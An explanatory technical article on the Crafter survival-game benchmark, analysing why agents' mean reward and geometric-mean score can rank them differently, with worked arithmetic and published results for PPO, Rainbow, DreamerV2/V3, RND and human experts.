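# Reward and score as measures of open-world agents: when they diverge and what the gap shows

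## What do reward and score measure in an open-world survival game?

An open-world survival game, of which Minecraft is the best-known example, puts a player on a large map with no set route. The player has to gather materials, make tools, find food and stay alive. Researchers use simpler games of this kind to test agents, which are programs that observe a game and choose actions in it. One such game tests many abilities that older benchmarks test separately.

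Researchers commonly measure how well an agent plays by its reward, which it collects during a game, and its score, which they compute from how often it reaches each of a fixed list of milestones. The two usually rise together, but the game Crafter helps show why they can diverge. Hafner (2021) introduced Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* as a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, small enough that he could train an agent in it within a day on one graphics processor. Researchers still use it, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on current language models in it for *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*.

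### The game

An episode is one play of Crafter, which ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. Each episode takes place on a new map, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The map is 64 by 64 cells and contains grassland, forest, lakes, mountains, and caves that may hold ore or lava. In the standard version, the agent sees only a small colour image that shows the map up to four cells to either side and three cells up and down, with its inventory underneath.

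The player has levels of health, food, water and rest, each with a maximum of nine. Food, water and rest run down over time, and the player restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from a lake and sleeping. If any of the three reaches zero, health drains; otherwise it slowly recovers. Zombies roam the grassland, in greater numbers at night, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. Walking into lava kills the player immediately.

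At each step the agent picks one of 17 actions. It can do nothing, move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front of it, or sleep. It can also place a stone, table, furnace or plant, or make a pickaxe or sword out of wood, stone or iron. An action has no effect if the agent does not meet its requirements.

Hafner defined 22 achievements, the milestones on which both measures rest:

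- seven for collecting: wood, stone, coal, iron, diamond, a sapling, and a drink of water
- six for making: a pickaxe and a sword in each of wood, stone and iron
- four for placing: a stone, a table, a furnace and a plant
- two for defeating a zombie and a skeleton
- two for eating a cow and a ripe plant
- one for waking up after a sleep

An agent unlocks an achievement the first time it reaches it in an episode. The list resets each episode, so an agent that made a stone pickaxe in the last episode has to make another in this one for the achievement to count.

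Some achievements require no earlier ones. For example, a player can drink from a lake in its first minute if one is nearby. Others depend on a long chain of earlier achievements, and the longest runs from collecting wood to mining a diamond. The player collects wood from trees and uses it to place a table. Near the table, it can use more wood to make a wood pickaxe, which can mine stone and coal. It then uses wood and stone to make a stone pickaxe for mining iron, and more stone to build a furnace. Near both a table and a furnace, it can turn wood, coal and iron into an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can mine a diamond.

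Two sets of figures indicate how quickly this chain gets harder. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) counts the distinct items a player needs before it can obtain each resource, and measures how many steps the paper's own expert agent typically took to obtain it. The agent played Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of the game with closely matching rules. Hafner recorded 100 episodes by five human players who had read the instructions and practised for several hours.

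| Resource | Tool required | Items needed first | Median steps, expert agent (Park and colleagues) | Human episodes that reached it (Hafner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | none | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| Stone | wood pickaxe | 3 | 32 | 100% |
| Iron | stone pickaxe | 5 | 111 | 53% |
| Diamond | iron pickaxe | 9 | 712 | 12% |

Each of the nine items on the way to a diamond is itself an achievement, so an episode that ends with a diamond contains at least ten unlocks. Eating a plant is even harder for people, who manage it in 8% of episodes. The player must find a sapling, plant it, and then stay alive and keep the plant alive for hundreds of steps until the fruit is ripe.

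### Reward and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After every action the game returns a number, the reward, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. The choice of reward therefore determines what the agent learns to do.

Crafter's reward has two parts:

- +1 when the agent unlocks an achievement, that is, the first time it reaches that achievement in the current episode
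- −0.1 for every health point lost, and +0.1 for every health point regained

Every achievement gives a reward of +1, whether it is collecting a diamond or drinking water, but only the first time in each episode. After the first piece of wood, the next twenty add no reward, although the player may need them to build things that do. Death carries no penalty beyond the one for lost health points.

The return is the sum of all the rewards in one episode, and researchers usually report its average over many episodes. Suppose an agent collects wood several times, places a table, makes a wood pickaxe, drinks from a lake, and then dies to a zombie. Its four unlocks add 4 to the return. Its health fell from nine points to zero, which subtracts 0.9 however often it rose and fell in between, so the return is 3.1.

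Health can lower the return by at most 0.9 in total, so, as Hafner notes, rounding the return up to the next whole number gives the number of achievements unlocked. The analysis scripts that Hafner (2021) released with the game don't track health. They compute an episode's return as the number of achievements unlocked minus 0.9, as if every episode ended in death. The mean return is therefore within one point of the average number of different achievements the agent unlocks per episode. The maximum return is 22, and Hafner's human players averaged 14.3.

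Many papers print the mean return under the heading "Reward". Crafter's own scoreboard, for example, lists the human figure of 14.3 as a reward, while Hafner's paper labels the same number a return.

### Success rate and score

The success rate of an achievement is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once. An agent has 22 success rates, one for each achievement, which together show what it can and cannot do. Hafner computes them over all the episodes an agent plays during a training budget of one million steps, so early mistakes count.

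The score condenses the profile into one number. Write $s_i$ for the success rate of achievement $i$, on a scale from 0 to 100. Then

$$S = e^{L} - 1, \qquad \text{where } L = \frac{\ln(1+s_1) + \ln(1+s_2) + \cdots + \ln(1+s_{22})}{22}$$

The score is the geometric mean of the 22 success rates, with 1 added to each rate beforehand and subtracted from the result. The geometric mean is the 22nd root of the 22 numbers multiplied together, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and then undoing the logarithm. The score runs from 0, for an agent that never unlocks anything, to 100, for an agent that unlocks everything in every episode.

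The added 1 keeps a single zero entry from making the whole score zero, as it would in a plain geometric mean. None of the agents that Hafner trained for his benchmark learned to collect iron or diamonds, so without the offset they would all have scored at or near zero, whatever else they could do.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a game has only three achievements and an agent collects wood in 90% of episodes, stone in 20%, and a diamond in none.

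- Adding 1 gives 91, 21 and 1.
- Their logarithms are 4.511, 3.045 and 0, with an average of 2.518.
- Undoing the logarithm gives 12.4, and subtracting 1 gives a score of 11.4.

The ordinary average of the three success rates is 36.7, far above the score of 11.4, because the agent never finds a diamond. Raising the success rate for wood from 90% to 95% would increase the score only to 11.6. If the agent instead found a diamond in one episode out of a hundred, with wood still at 90%, the score would rise to 14.6.

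### One record, two summaries

Both measures can be computed from a table with one row for each episode and one column for each of the 22 achievements. A cell is 1 if the agent unlocked that achievement in that episode and 0 if it did not. The sum of a row, adjusted for health, is the return of that episode. The average of a column is the success rate of that achievement, and the score is the geometric mean of the 22 success rates (with its offset).

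Li and colleagues define their measures this way, with one indicator for each pair of episode and achievement. From these indicators they compute the score and what they call progress, the average share of the 22 achievements unlocked per episode. They also report the return, including the changes in health. Their agents had at most 160 actions per episode, far fewer than the 712 steps that Park and colleagues' expert typically took to reach a diamond, so they were likely to unlock the hardest achievements only rarely, however well they played.

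The return and the score therefore both measure performance on the same task. An agent can raise its score only through unlocks, and every unlock also adds a point of reward. The two numbers differ in how they weight the unlocks.

### Why Hafner prefers the score

On *Crafter*'s PyPI page, Hafner tells researchers to report success rates and score rather than reward. He argues that some achievements are far harder than others, and that a measure that counts every achievement equally gives an agent little credit for occasionally reaching the hard ones. He considers it a meaningful improvement to collect a diamond 1% of the time rather than never, but not to collect wood 95% of the time rather than 90%. A designer could weight each achievement by difficulty, but would first have to decide how hard each one is. The score's geometric mean makes that decision unnecessary because the agent's own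 success rates set the weights. A gain on a rare achievement raises the average of the logarithms more than an equal gain on a common one.

*HERAKLES* (2025), a paper on language-model agents that gradually acquire skills, gives the same reason for using the formula. It applies the formula to 17 goals rather than 22, so its scores are not directly comparable with Hafner's.

The weakness in this argument is that the formula accounts only for how rarely an agent unlocks an achievement, not for how hard it is. Hafner partly concedes this by saying that tasks count according to their difficulty "to the agent". An achievement may be rare because it is hard for the agent, or because the agent seldom attempts it. Hafner's human experts placed a plant in 24% of their episodes, while an agent choosing its actions at random did so in 44.6%. People who can mine iron can surely plant a sapling, so they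 probably had other things to do. The score nevertheless treats planting as harder for the experts than for the random agent, and an expert who started planting more often would gain more from it.

Another of Hafner's reasons concerns agents that never see the reward. Crafter has two benchmarks, one in which the agent can learn from the reward and one in which the reward is hidden. Agents in the second must learn from intrinsic objectives, which are signals they generate themselves. One such agent, RND, seeks out images that its prediction network handles badly, because bad predictions suggest that it has seen few similar images. Researchers evaluate agents in both benchmarks by the same success rates and score.

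Return is a poor measure for the second group. An agent driven by novelty may learn to make a table, make a few, and then move on to other things. It looks weak if judged by how many milestones it reaches in a typical late episode, but a good deal better if judged by the range of things it has managed at least occasionally. The second measure fits the purpose of its training, which was to explore widely. Hafner also argues that the score can separate two agents with similar rewards when one of them has explored more widely.

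Hafner cautions that agents that learn from the reward are trained to raise their return, so the score measures something they optimise only indirectly. This can change how they rank. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists the mean return next to the score because the return is what training optimises. Hafner expects reward and score to rise together in general, but he notes that an agent with limited capacity may earn the most reward by mastering the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones. Its return would then rise while its score increased only slowly.

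The caveat applies differently to a language model that plays Crafter without any training in the game, as in some of the tests by Li and colleagues. Such a model has not been trained to increase its return or score in Crafter. It follows its instructions and draws on what it already knows about similar games, and return and score measure the outcome afterwards.

Hafner's example of the limited agent depends on what the agent chooses to practise, but the arithmetic must also allow reward and score to diverge, because both are calculated from the same table of ones and zeros. If every unlock counted in the score also earns a point of reward, how can an agent improve on one measure while staying level, or even falling, on the other?

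## Why can reward and score disagree when both count the same achievements?

The return adds up the 22 success rates, so every extra unlock counts the same. The score averages the logarithms of those rates, so an extra unlock raises it a lot if the agent seldom reaches that achievement, and hardly at all if the agent nearly always does. An agent that loses some common unlocks but gains a few rare ones can therefore raise its score while its return stays level or falls.

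### A sum and an average of logarithms

In the table of ones and zeros, the row totals count the unlocks in each episode and the column averages are the success rates. Averaging the row totals gives the same number as adding up the column averages, because either way one adds every cell in the table and divides by the number of episodes. With $s_i$ again as the success rate of achievement $i$ in per cent, the mean return is

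$$R = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_{22}}{100} + h$$

where $h$ is the average net change in health over an episode, somewhere between −0.9 and 0.

The health term can give different returns to two agents with identical success rates. If one dies in every episode and the other always survives to the time limit in full health, their returns differ by 0.9 but their scores are the same. That difference is nearly the reward for one unlock per episode, which matters for weak agents that average two or three. Any larger disagreement must come from the success rates.

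Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* that, if one ignores health, the reward is the arithmetic mean of the 22 success rates and the score is their geometric mean. For this reason, they report the reward as a percentage of the maximum, so the human return of 14.3 out of 22 appears as 65.0%. They add that the score gives more weight to solving many achievements occasionally than to solving some of them consistently.

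The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. This still holds when Crafter's formula adds 1 to each rate. The score therefore cannot exceed the average success rate, and it falls further below that average as the rates become more uneven.

### What one more unlock is worth

The marginal value of an achievement is how much a measure rises when that achievement's success rate rises by one percentage point. In the return, this value is always 0.01, whether the achievement is collecting wood or collecting diamonds.

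In the score it takes two steps to find. Recall that $S = e^L - 1$, where $L$ is the average of the 22 values of $\ln(1+s_i)$. The slope of $\ln(1+s_i)$ is $1/(1+s_i)$, and $L$ contains one twenty-second of it. The slope of $e^L$ is $e^L$ itself, which equals $1+S$. Multiplying the two slopes gives

$$\frac{dS}{ds_i} = \frac{1+S}{22\,(1+s_i)}$$

For an agent with a score of 10, about the level of the best agent Hafner trained for his original paper, $(1+S)/22 = 0.5$, which makes the marginal values easy to calculate.

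| Current success rate | Score gained per percentage point | Return gained per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 9% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 49% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The marginal value halves between 0% and 1%, and at 99% it is a hundredth of what it was at the start.

These slopes quantify Hafner's argument that finding a first diamond matters more than collecting wood more reliably. When an agent goes from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of episodes, $1+s_i$ doubles from 1 to 2, which multiplies $1+S$ by the 22nd root of 2, or 1.032. When it goes from collecting wood in 90% of episodes to 95%, $1+s_i$ rises from 91 to 96, which multiplies $1+S$ by only 1.0024. At a score of 10, the diamond adds 0.35 points and the wood adds 0.03. The return rises by 0.01 for the diamond and by 0.05 for the wood. The wood improvement therefore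 raises the return five times as much as the diamond does, but raises the score only about a thirteenth as much.

The logarithm depends on ratios, so any doubling of $1+s_i$ has the same effect. Raising an achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% therefore increases the score exactly as much as raising it from 49% to 99%. The second improvement adds 0.5 to the agent's return, fifty times as much as the first.

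The factor $1+S$ in the numerator is the same for all 22 achievements, so it doesn't affect which one is worth most to a given agent. But it makes the same improvement worth more points to a stronger agent. Raising the success rate for collecting diamonds from 0% to 1% adds 0.16 points at a score of 4 and 1.6 points at a score of 50. A one-point gain therefore reflects a smaller improvement for a high-scoring agent than for a low-scoring one.

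Crafter's rules often prevent achievements from changing one at a time, as assumed so far. An agent cannot mine a diamond without first collecting iron and making an iron pickaxe. If it had never done any of these and then manages all three in one episode out of a hundred, three success rates rise from 0% to 1% together. One plus the percentage rate doubles for each achievement, which multiplies $1+S$ by 1.099, while the return rises by 0.03. One exceptional episode can therefore raise several rates from zero at once, where the score is most sensitive.

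### Two agents with the same return

Suppose two agents each unlock 13 achievements per episode on average.

The steady agent unlocks the same 13 achievements every time and no others. It collects wood, stone, coal, a sapling and water, makes the wood and stone tools, places a table, a stone and a plant, and wakes up after sleeping.

The varied agent does all of these in every episode except waking up, which it does in 20% of episodes. It also eats a cow, defeats a zombie, defeats a skeleton and places a furnace in 20% of episodes each. Twelve certain unlocks plus five that contribute 0.2 each again give an average of 13 per episode. Neither agent ever eats a ripe plant, collects iron, makes either iron tool or collects a diamond.

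| | Steady agent | Varied agent |
|---|---|---|
| Achievements at 100% | 13 | 12 |
| Achievements at 20% | 0 | 5 |
| Achievements at 0% | 9 | 5 |
| Mean unlocks per episode | 13 | 13 |
| Return, if every episode ends in death | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Sum of the 22 logarithms | 13 × 4.615 = 60.00 | 12 × 4.615 + 5 × 3.045 = 70.60 |
| Score | 14.3 | 23.8 |

The varied agent's score is two-thirds higher than the steady agent's, although their returns are equal. Its success rate is 80 percentage points lower on waking up, where the steady agent's rate is high, but 20 points higher on each of four achievements that the steady agent never unlocks.

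A little algebra shows why evening out the rates always raises the score. Take two achievements with success rates $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is the larger, and move $d$ percentage points from $a$ to $b$. The total, and with it the number of unlocks, stays the same. The product inside the geometric mean changes to

$$(1+a-d)(1+b+d) = (1+a)(1+b) + d\,(a-b-d)$$

The last term is positive when $d$ is smaller than the gap between the two rates, so any transfer that narrows the gap without reversing it increases the product. The product is 101 × 1 = 101 for rates of 100% and 0%, and 51 × 51 = 2,601 for two rates of 50%.

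Repeating such transfers until all 22 rates are equal gives the highest possible score for a given average number of unlocks. At an average of 13, every rate is then 13/22, or 59.1%, and the score is 59.1. Transfers in the opposite direction lower the score until every rate is either 100% or 0%, as they are for the steady agent, which scores 14.3. An average of 13 unlocks can therefore give any score from 14.3 to 59.1. The range is 1.9 to 22.7 at an average of five unlocks and 42.6 to 81.8 at 18. The average determines the score only when an agent unlocks nothing or everything.

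These ranges overlap widely, so reward and score can rank two agents in opposite orders. A hypothetical agent that unlocked each of the 22 achievements in 14.3% of episodes would match the steady agent's score while averaging 3.1 unlocks per episode.

No real agent will come near the upper limit, because the achievements depend on each other. Every diamond requires a table, so for the two to have equal success rates, the agent would have to find a diamond in every episode in which it placed a table. Agents that are still learning usually do well on easy achievements and badly on hard ones, which keeps their scores toward the lower end. People can get much closer to the upper limit. The success rates of Hafner's human experts add up to 13.9 unlocks, which allows scores between 17.8 and 63.2, and the experts scored 50.5. They tried different things in different episodes, and as a group they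 reached every achievement at least once.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the steady agent's success rate drops from 100% to 90% on three of its achievements, but it now unlocks four new ones in 1% of episodes each. It loses 0.30 unlocks per episode and gains 0.04, so its return falls by 0.26, while its score rises from 14.3 to 16.1.

### The 1 inside the logarithm

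Crafter's formula adds 1 to each success rate. Any positive number would stop a single zero from making the whole score zero, but the size of the number determines how much a rare unlock counts. A comment in the code Hafner released with the game describes the calculation as a geometric mean with an offset of 1%. His paper gives the formula but doesn't justify the choice of 1.

With a general offset $c$, the score becomes

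$$S_c = \exp\left(\frac{\ln(c+s_1) + \cdots + \ln(c+s_{22})}{22}\right) - c$$

The table shows the same cases under four offsets. Its second and third columns give the factor by which each improvement multiplies $c + S_c$.

| Offset $c$ | Diamond from 0% to 1% | Wood from 90% to 95% | Steady agent's score | Varied agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.115 | 1.0025 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| 1 (Crafter) | 1.032 | 1.0024 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
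| 10 | 1.0043 | 1.0022 | 31.2 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 1.0005 | 1.0012 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The varied agent's score is about two and a half times the steady agent's with an offset of 0.1, but only a fifth higher with an offset of 10. Over that range, the value of the first diamonds falls sharply, while the value of the improvement in wood hardly changes. The two values are equal at an offset of 22.5, and beyond that the wood counts for more, which reverses Hafner's example. As the offset grows further, the score approaches the ordinary average of the success rates, which is 59.1 for both agents.

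Someone can produce the last row of the table by accident if they enter success rates as fractions between 0 and 1 and leave the formula unchanged. The added 1 is then equivalent to 100 percentage points, so the result is almost an arithmetic mean and the varied agent's advantage nearly disappears. Hafner's script prints a warning when no rate is above 1, since the user may have made this mistake.

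An offset of 1 also works as a soft threshold. Well above 1%, the score responds to ratios between success rates. Far below 1%, the 1 dominates $1+s_i$, so even a large relative improvement barely changes the score. Moon, Yeom and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, trained an agent that collected iron in just over 3% of episodes and made iron tools in about 0.01%. Collecting iron accounts for roughly 1.4 points of its score of 21.8, while a tool made that rarely accounts for about 0.01 points. With an offset of 0.01, a success rate of 0.01% would count as much as a rate of 1% does now.

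The choice of offset therefore limits how much credit an agent can get from extremely rare events. A smaller offset would let a single diamond in ten thousand episodes visibly raise the score, while a larger one would make even a diamond in every hundred episodes too rare to notice. Choosing an offset means deciding how often an agent must unlock an achievement before it begins to matter.

### For and against averaging logarithms

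The main argument for the score is that a plain sum gives no extra credit for difficulty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this argument in a different field, the training of language models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks in each answer. The paper argues that when a rubric adds up its criteria, each one adds a fixed amount however hard it is to satisfy, so maximising expected reward favours the easiest ones. In a medical answer, a reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision about how urgently the patient needs care.

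The paper supports the argument by altering an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changes. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raises the reward considerably, while naming only the general topic adds nothing.

The expected reward in that setting is a weighted sum of success probabilities, and Crafter's return is the same kind of sum with equal weights. The analogy supports Hafner's worry about agents that master easy achievements and neglect hard ones. It is weaker late in a Crafter episode, because an agent that has unlocked every easy achievement gets no reward for repeating them and has only hard ones left to unlock. The sum gives no bonus for difficulty, but hard achievements still add to it. Training on the reward optimizes the agent for this sum, whatever measure researchers compute afterwards.

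Another argument for the geometric mean is that it needs no hand-picked weights. Hafner makes this argument on a poster about Crafter, both for tasks whose rewards differ in scale and for tasks that differ in difficulty. The argument holds for differences of scale. If one task's rewards are in the tens and another's are in the thousands, changing the units of either multiplies every agent's plain geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Crafter doesn't benefit from this because all 22 success rates are already percentages, and the offset in its score would break the property at low rates anyway.

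The formula accounts for difficulty only through rarity. Hafner's human experts made an iron pickaxe in 26% of episodes, slightly more often than they planted a sapling. By the marginal values above, raising their planting rate by one percentage point would therefore have increased their score slightly more than raising their pickaxe rate by the same amount. A designer assigning weights by hand would be unlikely to choose these, so leaving the weights implicit does not make them sensible.

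Moon and colleagues use the score as their main measure and say that it gives priority to challenging achievements. That description is fair only for agents that pursue every achievement as well as they can.

The most serious objection to the score is that it gives little weight to reliability. The steady agent is perfectly consistent from one episode to the next, yet it has the lowest score possible for its number of unlocks. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, nonetheless choose the score for their experiments because they consider it a good measure of consistent performance across subtasks. They compare it with the maximum total reward, and the score does reflect consistency better than a measure based on an agent's best result. It also favours similar success rates across different achievements, though not success at the same achievements every time.

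A related problem is that neither the score nor the return distinguishes a diamond that an agent knows how to find from one it came across by chance. But a 1% success rate from chance diamonds adds only 0.01 to the return, while that first percentage point raises the score more than any later one would. The score is therefore most sensitive to success rates based on the fewest successes, which makes it more vulnerable than the return to errors from small numbers of episodes.

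Reward and score both depend only on how often an agent unlocks each of the 22 achievements, so neither shows whether the unlocks happen in the same episodes. Suppose one agent unlocks everything in half its episodes and nothing in the rest, while another unlocks a different half of the achievements each time. If each achievement comes up equally often, the two agents have the same average number of unlocks and the same score. Crafter's rules would not allow the second pattern in full, but milder versions are possible. Finding out whether an agent can carry a long plan through to the end requires looking at individual episodes.

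Several research groups use an arithmetic measure instead of the score or alongside it. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) measures each episode by the fraction of the 22 achievements that the agent has unlocked by the end. Dedieu and colleagues report both reward and score so that others can compare results on either measure. Reporting both is more informative than reporting the score alone, because a score well below the average success rate means that the agent's abilities are uneven. Readers still need the success rates for individual achievements to see which ones are missing.

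*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), which compares people and agents in Crafter, measures typical performance and breadth separately. Its mean achievement score is the average fraction of achievements reached per episode, and its overall achievement score is the fraction reached at least once in any episode. The steady and varied agents tie at 59.1% on the mean. On the overall measure, the steady agent stays at 59.1% and the varied agent reaches 77.3%, or 17 of 22 achievements. The varied agent has therefore reached more kinds of achievement without unlocking more in an average episode. A lucky success can raise the overall measure even more than it raises Crafter's score, since one success in a thousand episodes counts as much as a thousand, but it barely changes the mean.

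## Which trained agents rank differently on reward and on score?

Several published pairs of agents rank differently by return than by score. Among Hafner's original baselines, PPO has a higher score than Rainbow but a lower return, and RND, a novelty-seeking agent, has a higher score than random play but only a third of random play's return. Most reversals between trained agents are small or rest on noisy figures. In the best-supported reversal, several recent agents earn a higher return than Hafner's human experts but have clearly lower scores.

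### Hafner's baselines

Hafner trained five agents for the benchmark in 2021. Three of them learned from the game's reward. PPO shifts in small steps towards actions that have earned more reward. Rainbow estimates how much reward each action will lead to and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to an action, and practises on those predictions. The other two, RND and Plan2Explore, trained without the reward. Plan2Explore uses a world model to plan towards situations it expects to learn the most from. For comparison, Hafner also ran an agent that acts at random.

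He gave each agent one million steps and repeated the training with ten random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run. The success rates and score cover all of training, but the return covers only the last 100,000 steps. In the table, the success rates are percentages, and unlocks per episode is their sum divided by 100.

| | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | Rainbow | PPO | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
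|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6 | 7.8 | 47.8 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 73 |
| Collect sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 97.4 | 66.7 | 86.6 | 67 |
| Place plant | 44.6 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 94.2 | 65.0 | 84.4 | 24 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Collect drink | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 52.3 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 100 |
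| Eat cow | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 26.1 | 12.0 | 17.1 | 89 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 21.1 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Make wood sword | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 20.1 | 40.2 | 45 |
| Defeat zombie | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 39.6 | 2.0 | 53.1 | 84 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Place stone | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 29.0 | 90 |
| Defeat skeleton | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 31 |
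| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 86 |
| Place furnace | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 32 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78 |
| Make stone sword | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 78 |
| Eat plant | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26 |
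| Make iron sword | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22 |
| Collect diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |
| **Unlocks per episode** | 2.28 | 1.90 | 2.08 | 5.17 | 4.64 | 7.84 | 13.90 |
| **Score (%)** | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 50.5 |
| **Return** | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 14.3 |

DreamerV2 leads the other agents on both measures. Below it, the order depends on the measure.

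The returns are not quite consistent with the success rates. The human return of 14.3 is higher than the 13.9 unlocks per episode, although health can only lower a return. The random agent averages 2.28 unlocks and loses 0.9 for dying, so its return should be about 1.4, but it is 2.1. Averaging over a different part of the run cannot explain this difference, because the random agent never learns. Unlocks per episode are therefore a safer basis for comparison, because they come from the same episodes as the score.

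### RND and Plan2Explore against random play

The random agent wakes up after sleeping in 93.6% of its episodes. Sleeping is one of its 17 actions, so it chooses to sleep at least once in almost every episode. PPO, Rainbow and DreamerV2 wake up about as often, which means nearly one unlock per episode in their totals requires no learning.

RND gets that easy unlock for waking up much less often, at a rate of only 7.8%, because an agent that looks for new images has little reason to sleep. It also collects and plants fewer saplings, but it drinks, collects wood, and makes tables and wood tools more often. The next table shows how each change affects the number of unlocks and the sum of the 22 logarithms used to compute the score.

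| Change from random play to RND | Unlocks per episode | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Waking up | −0.858 | −2.38 |
| Collecting and placing saplings | −0.393 | −1.09 |
| Drinking | +0.428 | +1.64 |
| Collecting wood and placing a table | +0.375 | +1.88 |
| Making a wood pickaxe and a wood sword | +0.045 | +2.01 |
| Seven rarer achievements | +0.022 | +1.73 |
| Total | −0.381 | +3.79 |

The wood tools add only one unlock in about 22 episodes, but they offset most of the score that RND loses by not waking up. The seven rarer achievements, which include collecting stone and defeating a skeleton, add one unlock in about 45 episodes and raise the score by nearly as much as the wood tools do. RND therefore scores higher than random play despite unlocking fewer achievements. It unlocks 15 different achievements at least occasionally, but drinking is the only one it unlocks in more than half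 of its episodes.

Plan2Explore shows a milder version of the same pattern. It still wakes up in 47.8% of episodes, so its total of 2.08 unlocks is closer to the random agent's 2.28, and its published return is the same as the random agent's. Hafner describes it as foraging for food and defeating monsters more often than random play. It eats cows and defeats zombies only slightly more often, with rates of 0.7% against 0.4% and 0.2% against 0.1%. Most of its advantage comes from drinking, placing tables and making wood tools.

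This supports Hafner's view that the score suits agents trained to explore, since these two have lower returns mainly because they stopped doing things that random play does without any training. But a score of 2.1% is still very low, and neither agent made a wood pickaxe in more than one episode out of thirty.

### PPO against Rainbow

PPO has a higher score than Rainbow (4.6% vs. 4.3%) but a lower return (4.2 vs. 5.0). Rainbow also averages more unlocks per episode (5.17 vs. 4.64), so the two agents still rank differently when both measures use the same episodes.

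Rainbow's play is narrower and more reliable than PPO's. Rainbow collects and plants a sapling in almost every episode, and it defeats a zombie in 39.6% of episodes, compared with 2.0% for PPO. PPO gets further along the chain of tools. It makes a wood pickaxe in 21.1% of episodes, compared with 4.8% for Rainbow, and sometimes goes on to mine and place stone. Collecting and placing stone give PPO only 0.045 more unlocks per episode than Rainbow, but they add 2.20 to its sum of logarithms relative to Rainbow's. That offsets most of the 2.61 it loses on zombies, where it gets 0.376 fewer unlocks per episode.

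In Hafner's results, PPO's success rates round to 0.0% for both stone tools and 0.1% for the furnace, which hardly supports his statement that PPO learned to make stone tools and furnaces. The difference in score comes from wood tools and a little stone.

PPO and Rainbow are also so close that their ranking is uncertain on either measure. Hafner reports scores of 4.6 ± 0.3 for PPO and 4.3 ± 0.2 for Rainbow, and returns of 4.2 ± 1.2 and 5.0 ± 1.3 respectively. He tuned Rainbow's settings for Crafter but gave PPO settings that others had tuned for Atari games, so the comparison is a poor guide to which method is better. The success rates are more useful than either ranking because they show that the two agents play badly in different ways.

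### PPO against DreamerV3

Moon and colleagues showed that PPO's settings had limited its score. They enlarged its network, a ResNet (a common image-processing design), and normalised the signals passing through it. These changes raised their PPO agent's score from 8.17% to 15.60%, still within one million steps. They compared it with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, which has about fifty times as many parameters as the PPO agent.

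| | Score (%) | Return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the larger network | 15.60 ± 1.66 | 10.32 ± 0.53 |
| DreamerV3, rerun by Moon and colleagues | 14.77 ± 1.42 | 10.92 ± 0.53 |
| DreamerV3, as first published | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.8 |

PPO has a higher score than DreamerV3 but a lower return, whichever DreamerV3 figures one uses. Taken at face value, these results suggest that PPO plays a little more broadly and DreamerV3 a little more reliably.

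The ranges overlap on both measures, but the evidence for DreamerV3's lead in return is stronger than the evidence for PPO's lead in score. Moon and colleagues report standard deviations over ten runs, which can be used to estimate the uncertainty in each average. In their own comparison, DreamerV3's lead in return is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, which is unlikely to be chance alone. PPO's lead in score is only about 1.2 times the standard error, so the two agents may well be equal on that measure.

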